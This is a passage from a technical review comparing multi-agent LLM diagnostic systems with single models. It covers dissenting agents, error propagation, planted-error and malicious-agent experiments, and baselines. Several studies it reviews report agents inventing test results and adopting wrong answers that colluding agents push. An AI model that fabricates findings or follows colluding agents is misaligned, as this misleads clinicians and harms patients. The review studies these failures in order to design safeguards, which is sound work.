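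Wang and colleagues describe silent agreement as a dominant type of failure because it was present in 61.9% of MedAgents' wrong answers and 68.1% of MDAgents'. But silent agreement was about as common across all cases, and for MedAgents on MedQA it was slightly less common among the wrong answers than among all questions. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant association between silent agreement and errors for both systems, though it appears weak from these percentages. Many of the teams that agreed silently would probably have been wrong after a discussion too.

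The dissenting agent looks for overlooked diagnoses, weak reasons and contradictions. On simple questions it comments on the moderator's first diagnosis. On moderate ones it joins the team in an assigned medical role, and on the most complex it moves between teams and chooses its own role. Its tone becomes more forceful when the others agree quickly and uncritically. On moderate questions the discussion can end if two objections in a row produce no real disagreement. Wang and colleagues tested the parts on hard MedQA questions, with GPT-4o as the base model:

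| Version | Accuracy | Silent cases among moderate questions |
|---|---|---|
| No dissenting agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Comments to the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Takes part in the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, with adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The full version improved accuracy by 14 points. With about 100 questions, some of that could be chance, and the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to rank the designs. The objections also give the team more opportunities to reconsider, so a control agent that neutrally asked everyone to recheck the case would help show whether opposition itself matters.

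An agent told to disagree is pushed to object to right and wrong diagnoses alike, so its objection is weak evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. The benefit has to come from what the other agents find when they respond. In one published case, two specialist agents favoured a newer diabetes drug for a woman with kidney disease. The dissenting agent, acting as a kidney specialist, asked how they would lower her blood pressure without raising her potassium, and suggested amlodipine. Both then switched to amlodipine. Agents that give way easily to their peers may give way as easily to an agent told to disagree, so a designer should count both the right diagnoses that objections overturn and the wrong ones they correct.

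### Removing the agent that disagrees

*MAC* (Masked Agent Collaboration; Peng, Bao and Yuan, 2025) takes the opposite approach and removes the outlier. Its agents work in layers, each of which reads the answers from the layer before. The software measures how similar each pair of answers is in meaning and masks the agent whose answer is least consistent with the others, so the next layer never receives that answer. This is meant to stop a confident mistake by one weak model from spreading.

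Peng and colleagues report that MAC outperformed a team of much larger open models by 16.55% and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.29% on NEJMQA, a set of medical questions. These results compare whole systems, and MAC also selects its models by size, speed and the diversity of their answers, so we cannot attribute its lead to masking alone.

Masking favours reports that agree with each other, whether or not they are right. Suppose the lung specialist and the cardiologist both favour embolism, and their reports have a similarity of 0.9. The surgeon's report on dissection has a similarity of 0.4 to the lung specialist's and 0.5 to the cardiologist's. The average similarity is then 0.65 for the lung specialist, 0.70 for the cardiologist and 0.45 for the surgeon. The software masks the surgeon's report, even if it is the only one that mentions a blood pressure difference between the man's arms.

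In the debates that He and colleagues collected, the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of the 2–1 splits. A filter that removed every dissenter would have removed the right answer in those cases. Masking makes more sense when the pool contains weak models whose odd answers are mostly errors. A diagnostic team could instead use the same similarity scores to flag the surgeon's report for closer inspection, with the main model checking the blood pressure readings against the record before giving the report any weight.

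## How a mistake travels from one step to the next

Suppose the lung specialist's report lists a swollen calf, a common sign of a clot in the leg, although the man's record doesn't include one. If the main model accepts the swelling as fact and diagnoses an embolism, the mistake has passed from one step to the next, which is called error propagation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as an agent accepting another agent's wrong output as valid input. Free-text messages increase the risk because they leave more ways for a wrong output to look valid.

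Agents that share a base model can make the same mistake without exchanging messages. These correlated errors differ from propagated ones, which pass from one agent to another. If the lung specialist and the cardiologist both wrongly blame the long flight, a developer can ask the cardiologist again without showing it the lung specialist's report. The cardiologist will still blame the flight if the error is correlated, but should stop doing so if the error was propagated.

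Amplification means that a mistake becomes more credible as it travels. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim can look like evidence once other agents repeat it. In an example from *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (2025), four assistant agents recommend hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure. The doctor agent's answer mentions lisinopril, the drug in the guidelines, but treats the assistants' repeated agreement as a sign that practice has changed. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because the assistants were designed to collude and the doctor agent was biased towards consensus.

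### Which mistakes a later step can catch

The specialists in ConfAgents work separately, so a specialist's mistake can reach only the main model. The main model's own mistakes can affect every later step.

| Mistake | What happens next | Could a later step catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The main model is confident in a wrong diagnosis | The prediction set has one entry and the answer stands | No |
| The set has several entries but not the true diagnosis | The main model recruits specialists for the wrong diseases | Yes, because the final prompt still contains the case and all the options |
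| The manual lacks a relevant fact | Every specialist searches the same manual | Only if a model learned the fact in training |
| A specialist misreads the patient's record | A false finding enters its report | Yes, if the main model checks the record |
| A specialist misreads a passage from the manual | A false medical claim enters its report | Hardly, because the main model doesn't receive the passages |
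| The main model draws the wrong conclusion from the reports | The conclusion becomes the diagnosis | No |

A confident wrong first answer is the hardest mistake for a doctor to notice, because the system produces no specialist reports that might contradict it. A gap in the manual is also easy to miss, since a report doesn't show what the search failed to find.

Giving the main model the record doesn't guarantee that it will check the specialists' reports against it. If the surgeon agent turns "nobody compared the two arms" into "no difference between the arms", the main model could catch the error by checking the record. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which traced failed runs of general-purpose agent systems, suggests that such mistakes can persist for many steps. A misread observation typically went 8.5 steps before causing a visible problem, compared with 5 steps for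 an invented fact, although there were only ten misreadings. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained contradicting evidence that the agents didn't use.

Synthesis can also go wrong when the reports contain the right answer. Zhu and colleagues describe a system that reported any abnormality an agent claimed, so in some decisions one unsupported claim overturned a well-reasoned majority finding of normal.

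### Counting the mistakes in 1,000 cases

An invented group of 1,000 patients shows how these mistakes add up. The prediction sets contain the true diagnosis in exactly 95% of cases, so they miss it in 50. The main model answers 400 cases alone and gets 32 of them wrong. The other 600 go to the team, and in 18 of these the true diagnosis is outside the set. To keep the count simple, assume that the team gets all 18 wrong. In the remaining 582 cases, synthesis picks the right diagnosis 80% of the time. The number of correct diagnoses is then:

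(400 − 32) + 0.80 × 582 = 368 + 465.6 ≈ 834

A system with 95% coverage is right in only about 83% of cases. Of its 166 errors per 1,000 cases, 116 occur when the set of candidate diagnoses contains the true one but the main model chooses another. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit these errors.

Changing one step at a time shows where improvement would help most:

| Change | Correct diagnoses | Difference |
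|---|---|---|
| None | 834 | |
| The main model makes 16 mistakes alone instead of 32 | 850 | +16 |
| The sets miss 9 true diagnoses among the team's cases instead of 18 | 841 | +7 |
| The team gets 6 of the 18 missed diagnoses right after all | 840 | +6 |
| A gap in the manual halves accuracy in a tenth of the 582 cases | 810 | −23 |
| Synthesis is right 90% of the time instead of 80% | 892 | +58 |
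| Synthesis is right 70% of the time | 775 | −58 |

Synthesis matters most here because it accounts for most of the errors. Halving synthesis errors adds more than three times as many correct diagnoses as halving the main model's errors on the cases that model answers alone.

Raising the coverage could reduce the number of correct diagnoses. Suppose that with 98% coverage the main model answers only 200 cases alone, with 8 mistakes, and that the sets miss the true diagnosis in 12 of the other 800. If synthesis is still right 80% of the time when the set contains the true diagnosis, the total correct falls to 192 + 0.80 × 788 ≈ 822. The total falls because the main model had been right in 88% of the 200 cases newly sent to the team. These cases are easier, so synthesis may do better than 80% on them, and an overall synthesis rate of just over 81% would be enough to break even.

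Preventing the 32 mistakes that the main model makes alone could still matter most if many of them are missed dissections.

### A team built from the best components

The 1,000-case count depends on the assumption that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers choose the best model for each step separately. They used 2,400 real cases from MIMIC-IV of emergency patients with acute abdominal pain. The patients had appendicitis (957), an inflamed gallbladder (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (257), an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall.

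Bedi and colleagues tested 8 single-model and 26 multi-agent systems on three tasks: ordering tests, labelling laboratory values as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses. Each single-model system used one model for all three tasks, while each multi-agent system used a separate agent for each task. The researchers set aside 20 cases for developing prompts, used half of the rest to select components, and tested the systems on the remaining 1,190.

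They built one team, "Best of Breed", from the winner of each task:

- GPT-4o ordered the tests, because it covered the most guideline-recommended categories per test ordered.
- GPT-4.1 labelled the laboratory values, because it got the most right (85.4%).
- Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis, because it was the most accurate when it did all three tasks alone (78.0%).

This team diagnosed 67.7% of the test cases correctly, while the best team reached 77.4% and the best single model 75.6%. It beat only 2 of the 25 other teams. The best team's score is slightly inflated because Bedi and colleagues used the test results to identify it, but the gap of almost ten points between the two teams is far too large to be chance. Overall, teams were barely more accurate than single models, winning 52.9% of the pairwise comparisons.

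In the logs, when GPT-4o ended testing too early, Gemini often tried to order more tests, which the procedure didn't allow at that stage, and then made up the results. Best of Breed invented test results in 165 cases (13.9%), compared with 5 (0.4%) for the best team. Of the 174 cases that the best team got right and Best of Breed got wrong, 81 involved invented results and another 63 involved too little information.

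Bedi and colleagues give two explanations. They chose components using measures of whether an agent followed guidelines, but not of whether it collected the information the diagnosing agent needed. They also suggest that models from different families format and process information differently, so some of it gets lost between agents. In support of the second explanation, teams of three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for teams of one model and 74.8% for teams of two, though these differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

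The detailed results suggest that much of the gap has a simpler cause, the use of GPT-4o to order the tests. Four of the six teams with three different models used it for that task, and a team made up entirely of GPT-4o also scored only 71.0%. The table below compares teams that used GPT-4o for the last two tasks and differed only in the model that ordered the tests.

| Model that ordered the tests | Recommended categories covered | Correct diagnoses |
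|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 69.3% |

Changing only the first agent moved accuracy by eight points. In this comparison, GPT-4o ordered an average of 1.7 laboratory tests per patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash ordered 4.2. The selection measure divided coverage by the number of tests, which favored ordering fewer. Bedi and colleagues required coverage above 50%. GPT-4o reached 64% when working alone but fell below the limit as part of a team.

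Accuracy also depended on which model made the diagnosis. When GPT-4o ordered the tests and GPT-4.1 labelled the values, Llama diagnosed 71.9% of cases correctly, Claude 70.6% and Gemini 67.7%. Missing information seems to have reduced Gemini's accuracy the most, which partly supports the idea that some models work badly together.

The results come from one hospital and four diseases, and all the models are now old. The agents divided the work by task instead of by specialty, so there was no second agent working on the same question that might have noticed the missing tests. In ConfAgents, another specialist could make up for one specialist's omission. The size of the loss may therefore be different in other teams, but a hospital still can't infer a team's accuracy from its agents' individual scores.

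### What happens when researchers plant a mistake

Planting a mistake at a known point makes it easier to measure how far it spreads. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of team on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A factual error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the base model. An error in only one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Even the most accurate of the three base models lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. For a diagnostic team, this suggests that a mistake in the patient's record or the shared manual is much more dangerous than one specialist's misreading.

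A model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer when several agents repeat it. Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 models answer medical questions alone and then after reading scripted answers from other agents. When two agents gave the same wrong answer without reasons, the model under test adopted it on 15 of 40 MedQA questions. With only one such agent, it did so on none of 20. Models adopted a confident wrong answer 42% of the time and a hedged one 14%.

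Reasons made wrong answers more persuasive. On harder questions, a single agent whose argument drew on details of the case was followed 73% of the time, and two such agents 85%. This is a concern for synthesis because the main model reads this kind of argument. But the experiment didn't include a main model that had to weigh conflicting reports, and a dissenting specialist might reduce the effect.

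Mistakes may also do more damage when they come early. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated a doctor agent that talked first to a patient agent and then to a specialist agent. They inserted hints when the doctor agent's diagnosis had shifted sharply. Without hints, the doctor agent diagnosed 15 of 25 cases correctly. A wrong hint during the conversation with the patient reduced this to 8, and one during the later conversation with the specialist reduced it to 10 or 12. The results for early and late hints differed by only two to four cases, and in the main test wrong hints lowered accuracy only from 50% to 48%.

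### Whether a central coordinator contains mistakes

In ConfAgents, every report goes to one main model, which could filter out mistakes or pass them on. Experiments have given conflicting results. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in six systems for tasks such as programming and arithmetic. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams with a higher-level agent, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. They attribute the smallest drop to the higher-level agent receiving several versions of the same work, which makes one agent's error easier to correct.

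*MedSentry* (2025) found the opposite after putting one malicious agent into medical teams of five. A safety score fell by 6.0% in teams with a leader and by 2.6% in decentralised teams. After three rounds of discussion, the loss had grown to 17.2% in teams with a leader but stayed at 2% to 3% in decentralised teams. However, the evaluators scored the leader's verdict in teams with a leader and the whole discussion in decentralised teams, where four harmless agents can dilute the malicious agent's contribution. The score also measures whether responses to dangerous requests follow medical ethics, not whether diagnoses are accurate.

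*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that errors arising naturally in non-medical tasks grew by a factor of 4.4 with a central coordinator, 7.8 in decentralised teams and 17.2 among agents that worked independently. Independent agents exchange no messages, so the last figure can't measure mistakes spreading between them. Error growth was also not significantly linked to success once the analysis included other measures of coordination, so these estimates are weak evidence for using a coordinator.

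Even the results for chains conflict. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one wrong agent did the most damage when all agents could communicate, and a chain reduced the effect by up to 19%. The results may conflict because a chain limits how many agents a mistake reaches but makes the mistake worse if the next agent can't redo the work. A tester that receives faulty code has no correct version to compare it with. The main model in ConfAgents is better placed to catch a mistake because it has the patient's record and usually several reports. But if the main model is wrong, no agent above it can correct the diagnosis.

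### Designs that limit the spread

One safeguard is to go back to the original source. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs of general-purpose teams, mostly with deliberately damaged messages. About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate warning, and this share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. Resending a corrupted message only repeated the error, but fetching the evidence again worked. In one test, it rescued all 18 runs when only the first message was corrupted, and none when the new evidence was corrupted too. If the surgeon agent reports a blood pressure difference, the main model should therefore look for it in the record instead of asking the surgeon to confirm it.

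A second information path helps only if the mistake doesn't affect both paths. When Zhou and colleagues blocked a message after the paths separated, teams with a second path had a success rate about 66 points higher than teams without one. When the fault came before the paths separated, the difference was less than one point. Adding another specialist that searches the same manual therefore doesn't protect against a gap in that manual. A separate medical source might, if it doesn't have the same gap.

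Keeping sources attached to claims makes these checks easier. Each finding in a report could link to its place in the record and be labelled present, absent or not recorded. The "not recorded" label would prevent "nobody compared the two arms" from turning into "no difference". In the study by Bedi and colleagues, ordinary software could probably have caught many of the 165 cases with invented results by rejecting any result without a matching entry in the record.

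Asking an agent again in private can reveal whether it changed its answer because of the other agents. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues flagged an answer when it matched the other agents' answer but differed from the one the model gave alone. On MedQA, this raised false alarms in 7 of 65 checks (11%). A language model that read only the discussion did better on text, but it flagged almost every answer about X-rays because it didn't receive the images. On hard questions, instructing the model to review the discussion critically reduced how often it adopted wrong answers from 64% to 12%.

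The main model in ConfAgents already makes a private first diagnosis that later answers can be compared with. Whenever synthesis changes that diagnosis, software could trigger a check of the finding responsible for the change.

Once a check has found a problem, developers still need to locate its origin. Yu and colleagues estimate how much each agent's work has deteriorated and subtract the part that the agents before it explain:

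local fault = own deterioration − weighted deterioration of the agents it depends on

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. When they deliberately disabled one agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for comparing how much each agent's work had changed. In a separate test, restoring the original instructions of the agent it selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, almost matching the intact teams' 32%. The distinction between where an error appears and where it starts also matters for Best of Breed, where the invented results appeared in the diagnosing agent's output but often began with tests that another agent had failed to order.

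## Whether the team does better than one model

A team can correct a mistake that a single model would have made, but it also has more steps at which a new mistake can enter. To find out which effect is larger, researchers compare the team with the single-model baseline, the same base model answering alone. A fair comparison needs four things:

- **The same base model.** A team that mixes models, like the three-company team described earlier, should face its best member.
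- **The same retrieval.** If only the team can search a medical manual, a higher score may come from the manual.
- **The same number of calls.** Five agents that each speak three times call the model 15 times. The single model should then also answer 15 times and give its most common answer, a method called self-consistency.
- **Enough cases.** Suppose that in 10% of cases only one of the two is right, and that the team leads by 3 points. Over n cases the lead is 0.03n, with a standard error of about √(0.10n). It reaches two standard errors only at n = 4 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 440 cases. Many tests use 100 or 200.

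### ConfAgents and its baselines

ConfAgents with GPT-4o scored 80.2% on MedQA, 23 points more than GPT-4o alone with a bare prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o alone with two worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised its score to 72.4%, closing two thirds of the gap without increasing the response time.

| Question set (GPT-4o) | Bare prompt | Two worked examples | Best other team | ConfAgents |
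|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 72.4% | 79.9% (ColaCare) | 80.2% |
| MMLU, medical parts | 68.0% | 78.3% | 80.4% (MDAgents) | 80.7% |
| MedBullets | 45.8% | 68.5% | 72.1% (MedAgents) | 70.8% |
| AfriMedQA (African exams) | 47.5% | 60.9% | 61.9% (MDAgents) | 64.6% |

Averaged over the four sets, ConfAgents beats the bare prompt by almost 20 points and the prompt with examples by 4. With DeepSeek-V3, the examples helped on only one set, and ConfAgents led the best single-model method by 3.5 to 11.7 points. Access to the manual might explain that lead, since none of the single-model versions could search it, but a weak prompt can't. In Riccio and colleagues' test on MedAgentsBench, a general agent with retrieval did as well as a specialist panel.

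ConfAgents' lead over other teams is also uncertain. MedAgents beat it on MedBullets with GPT-4o, and on MMLU with DeepSeek-V3 (84.4% against 80.0%). On MedQA with GPT-4o, ConfAgents led ColaCare by 0.3 points, while most scores have a reported spread of three to five points. The spread somewhat overstates the uncertainty in these differences, because every system answered the same questions. Counting the questions that only one of two systems got right would give a more precise comparison, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that count.

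The baseline scores differ between two tables in the same paper. With GPT-4o on MedQA, the bare prompt scores 48.6% in one table and 56.8% in the other, while MedAgents scores 58.8% and 78.8%. MedAgents' advantage over the bare prompt is therefore about 10 points in one table and 22 in the other. The tables may use different samples of questions, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

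The savings are easier to believe. On MedQA with GPT-4o, ConfAgents took 9 seconds per question, while the other teams took between 25 and 70 seconds. It generated half as many tokens as MDAgents, the fastest of the other teams, but its total token count, including the text the model had to read, was only 18% lower. MDAgents was faster than ConfAgents in some tests, such as MMLU with DeepSeek-V3.

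Both base models date from 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Six teams against the model they run on

In their audit, Zhu and colleagues also compared the six team systems with a single model. The comparison covers 24 combinations of question set and base model, almost all with 100 cases. The table shows averages of the published scores and how often each team beat the single model.

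| System | Average accuracy | Better than the single model | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 73.7% | | | |
| ColaCare | 74.3% | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Multi-Agent Conversation | 74.3% | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| MDAgents | 74.0% | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| ReConcile | 73.6% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| MedAgents | 73.3% | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| HealthcareAgent | 70.2% | 5 | 1 | 18 |

Overall, the teams scored higher than the single model 57 times, equalled it 17 times and scored lower 70 times. The imbalance comes from HealthcareAgent, which adds safety supervisors instead of medical specialists. Without it, the teams scored higher 52 times and lower 52 times, as one would expect if they made no difference on average. Bedi and colleagues' test on patients with abdominal pain had similar results.

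Most of these teams made more calls than the single model, and the extra attempts could have explained a clear win. Because the teams did not clearly win even with more calls, the results are stronger evidence against a benefit from using a team.

The averages combine some results that differ widely. With GPT-5.2, the teams beat the single model in 10 comparisons, tied in 6 and lost in 20. On PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 alone scored 77%, and the six teams scored between 67% and 72%. With Gemini-3-Flash, all six teams beat the single model on the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA (69% to 73%, against 66%) and on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images (72% to 79%, against 69%).

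All six wins are measured against the same single-model score, so they are weaker evidence than six independent wins would be. If Gemini-3-Flash scored low by chance on those 100 questions, every team looks better by comparison. GPT-5.2 may have scored high by chance on PubMedQA, which would make the teams look worse. Running each single model several times would show how much of each pattern is due to chance.

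### Four ways to organise a diagnosis

A list of answer options may leave a team little to contribute. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, used 302 cases of rare disease without answer options. GPT-5.1 had to name the disease from what a doctor would know after a first consultation. Almasoud compared a single call with three kinds of team:

- In the hierarchical team, a resident lists three diagnoses, a senior resident cuts the list to two, and an attending physician picks one.
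- In the collaborative team, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist work separately, and a chairman combines their opinions.
- In the adversarial team, one agent proposes a diagnosis, a critic must find evidence against it, the first agent replies, and a judge decides.

GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. It gave full credit for the right disease and half credit for a closely related one or a less specific name.

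| Structure | Score | Right diagnosis mentioned along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 48.5% | not applicable |
| Hierarchical | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Collaborative | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 27.3% | 44.0% |

The hierarchical team's lead of 1.5 points amounts to four or five correct diagnoses and could easily be chance, but the adversarial team's loss of 21 points is too large to put down to chance. The critic had to object however strong the first diagnosis was, and some of the largest drops were in easy categories, such as allergic diseases, where the score fell from a perfect 10 to 4. In the version of the chest-pain case where a scan clearly shows a clot, such a critic would still have to argue against an embolism.

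Almasoud defines the reasoning gap as the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was mentioned, minus the final score. For the adversarial team, the gap is 16.7 points. It only roughly measures how often the judge rejected a correct diagnosis, because mentions were counted only if they matched a keyword exactly, while the final score accepted synonyms and gave half credit. The true number of rejections may therefore be higher.

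The collaborative team scored 5.0 out of 10 on respiratory diseases, against 1.4 for the single call. But the 302 cases were spread over 33 categories, an average of about nine each, so two or three diagnoses could produce that difference. That difference isn't enough evidence for sending lung patients to a team.

### Giving the single model the same material

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMR*, come close to separating teamwork from the material that the agents read. Their system stores written lessons from questions it has already answered, including warnings about its mistakes, and looks them up for new questions. A planner picks medical departments, one agent per department analyses the question, and a summary agent decides. Shi and colleagues removed the team, the lessons, or both, using the small model Qwen3-8B on MedQA:

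| | Summary agent alone | Full team |
|---|---|---|
| Without stored lessons | 70.5% | 74.3% |
| With stored lessons | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The team adds 3.8 points without the lessons and 2.9 with them. On MedMCQA it adds 3.4 points either way. The lessons add about twice as much as the team does, and a single agent can use them too. A developer who compared only the full system with the bare model would attribute a gain of almost 11 points to the team design, although teamwork contributes three or four of them. Even those points may come from the team making several model calls while the single agent makes one, rather than from the specialties.

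A staged procedure can also improve accuracy a lot without any specialists. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) ran a small medical model through five stages, including retrieval and a list of candidate diagnoses. Its accuracy on 915 difficult cases rose from 24.0% to 60.1%. The developers credit the workflow alone, although the model had no retrieval when tested without the workflow.

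The team's apparent benefit also depends on how well the single model does. Zhu and colleagues appear to have used the same Qwen model as Shi and colleagues, and MDAgents reached similar accuracy on MedQA in both studies, 80% and 77.8%. But the single model scored 81% in Zhu and colleagues' audit and only 70.2% in Shi and colleagues' test. That difference is the main reason the team looks valuable in Shi and colleagues' test but not in the audit. Differences in the prompt, or in how long the model could reason before answering, might explain it.

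### Giving the single model the same number of calls

Since the early experiments, the case for debate has been weaker when the methods being compared make the same number of model calls. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested three agents over two rounds of debate on school mathematics. Debate did slightly better than a vote among three separate answers, but clearly worse than a vote among as many answers as the debate had used.

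Newer methods sometimes pass this test. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) compares three agents debating over three rounds with nine separate answers from one model, and its debate method has the higher average accuracy on all three base models. Both sides use nine calls, but the debate method also draws on a memory of past experience that the single model doesn't have. The questions were also not specifically medical.

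Lu and colleagues compared CAMP with self-consistency, in which they took a vote over ten answers from one model. The vote gave almost no benefit, with an F1 score of 78.9 against 78.7 for a single call. But at temperature 0 the ten answers were nearly identical, so this result doesn't show what a vote over ten different answers would have achieved.

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of a medical team. Five specialist agents, all running on the same model, go through seven rounds in which they list diagnoses separately, challenge each other and hold a ranked vote. The test has 570 short cases, each with several correct diagnoses. With Qwen-2.5-32B as the base model, the team found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent sampled 35 times, which found 53.7%. The 35 samples match the team's five agents answering in seven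 rounds. A single agent that went through the same seven rounds found 5.4 percentage points fewer than it did with one plain call, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the team's advantage.

Recall, the share of correct diagnoses found, favors long lists, and in the last round the team's agents are explicitly asked for dangerous diagnoses that the others may have missed. This would help the man with chest pain if it put dissection on the list and led someone to order a scan, but it wouldn't help the main model choose between dissection and embolism. The 35 answers also match the team only in the approximate number of calls. The team's agents read far more text because they receive one another's arguments.

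### Whether stronger models leave less to gain

Lu and colleagues ran CAMP with four base models on the same 2,000 hospital records. The gain was smallest with GPT-5.4, by far the strongest of the four.

| Base model | F1 alone | F1 with CAMP | Exactly right alone | Exactly right with CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 87.5 | 44.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 82.2 | 60.5% | 63.2% |
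| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 85.1 | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 74.7% | 75.7% |

With GPT-5.4, CAMP added 1.4 points of F1 and got 20 more lists exactly right. GPT-5.4's lower error rate explains only part of this small gain, since CAMP reduced the number of lists containing an error by 41% with Llama but by 4% with GPT-5.4. The remaining mistakes may be ones that every copy of GPT-5.4 makes. GPT-5.4 alone also outscored CAMP on each of the other three models, so a hospital using one of those models would have gained more by switching to GPT-5.4 than by adding CAMP.

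Coburn and colleagues found a similar trend, with smaller gains for models that did well alone. Using a team of agents raised recall by 4 to 12 points for every model except the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose recall fell by 3.7 points. The researchers suggest that this model had too little medical knowledge to reject the other agents' weak proposals.

Few studies have tested this directly with current models. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote second opinions on 190 difficult published cases. Each model first wrote separate opinions in up to five specialist roles, then reviewed and combined them into a joint report. A judge model rated the joint report above the leading specialist's opinion on every shared criterion. On a scale from 0 to 3, the score for setting the right priorities rose from 2.31 to 2.83.

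The score for the clinical conclusion, which includes whether the diagnosis is right, rose only from 1.27 to 1.38. The judge was also least reliable on this score, with an average error of 1.67 points against physicians' ratings. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that the joint report used more calls and more text. The baseline was also one specialist's view instead of a complete report by a general agent, so the comparison mainly shows that combining and revising the opinions made a better document.

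Reports that took more discussion did not score higher. Those that every role accepted in the first round averaged about 2.5, and those that took longer averaged about 2.4. Part of this difference is due to the models, since GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best reports and usually needed only one round. The choice of model affected scores more than the report format did. The best model's structured reports scored 0.57 points higher than the worst model's.

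The gain was also modest in a related task, explaining the results of health check-ups. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), one of four judge models gave the team 1.80 out of 2 and the single agent 1.70. The same judge found critical failures in 16 of the team's 120 answers and 18 of the single agent's.

### Hard cases and selective use

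Teams seem to help most where the single model does badly. Coburn and colleagues divided their cases into four groups by the single agent's score. The team raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.36 in the hardest group, but lowered precision (the share of listed diagnoses that were correct) by 8.3 points in the easiest. Across four base models, the single agent found no correct diagnosis in an average of 89 cases, and the team found at least one in 48 of those.

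As with MedAgentsBench, chance could produce some of this pattern, because the single agent's scores determined which cases counted as hard or easy. Sorting the cases by one run and measuring the gain against another would remove this effect. It would also help to count how many of the 89 failures the 35 repeated answers could correct.

If the pattern is real, it supports calling the team selectively, and ConfAgents' results show how much time this can save. Compared with GPT-4o given two worked examples, MedAgents answered 6.4 more MedQA questions correctly per hundred but took 69 seconds longer on each question, or about 18 minutes for every additional correct answer. ConfAgents answered 7.8 more correctly per hundred and took 8 seconds longer on each question, or less than two minutes for every additional correct answer.

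Instead of calling a team, the gate could send the uncertain cases to a single general agent with the same manual. This would probably keep most of the savings, but Zhao and colleagues did not include it as a control in their tests.

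## What clinical reliability requires beyond accuracy

A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic team needs to know more than how often the team's answers are right. Clinical reliability combines six properties, each of which the hospital can test separately.

| Property | How to test it | The recruit-and-synthesise design |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real patients | Compare the system's diagnoses with confirmed ones in consecutive patients | Largely untested: ConfAgents has answered exam questions, and CAMP has read finished discharge summaries |
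| Confidence that matches correctness | Count how often answers given with 90% confidence are right | Could supply it, but the existing guarantee covers only the gate |
| Few harmful errors | Weight each error by the damage it could do | Untested |
| Stable answers | Run the same case several times, then reword it | Untested |
| A record that a clinician can verify | Have clinicians trace each claim to the patient's notes or a medical source | Supplies part of it: CAMP's specialists quote the notes, but ConfAgents doesn't ask for citations |
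| A known path to a human | Check which cases reach a doctor, and how quickly | Could supply it, because the gate already flags doubtful cases |

### A simulated surgical team

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one of the few tests of a team on real patients in *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*. They tried to predict which patients would suffer a stroke, a brain haemorrhage, paraplegia or a coma after surgery for aortic dissection, so the test begins after doctors have made the diagnosis. They used the records of 763 earlier patients and 120 later ones at one Chinese hospital.

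The system used the same three agents for every patient instead of recruiting specialists. The agents were a heart surgeon, an anaesthetist and a neurologist, all running on the same base model. Each estimated the probability of a complication, and they talked until their estimates were within 0.1 of one another or 17 rounds had passed. A supervisor agent then averaged the estimates to produce the prediction, and used synthesis only to write a summary explaining it.

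The prompt in half of the versions also contained summary statistics from 533 of the earlier patients, such as typical laboratory values for patients with and without complications. The table shows the area under the ROC curve with GPT-5 as the base model.

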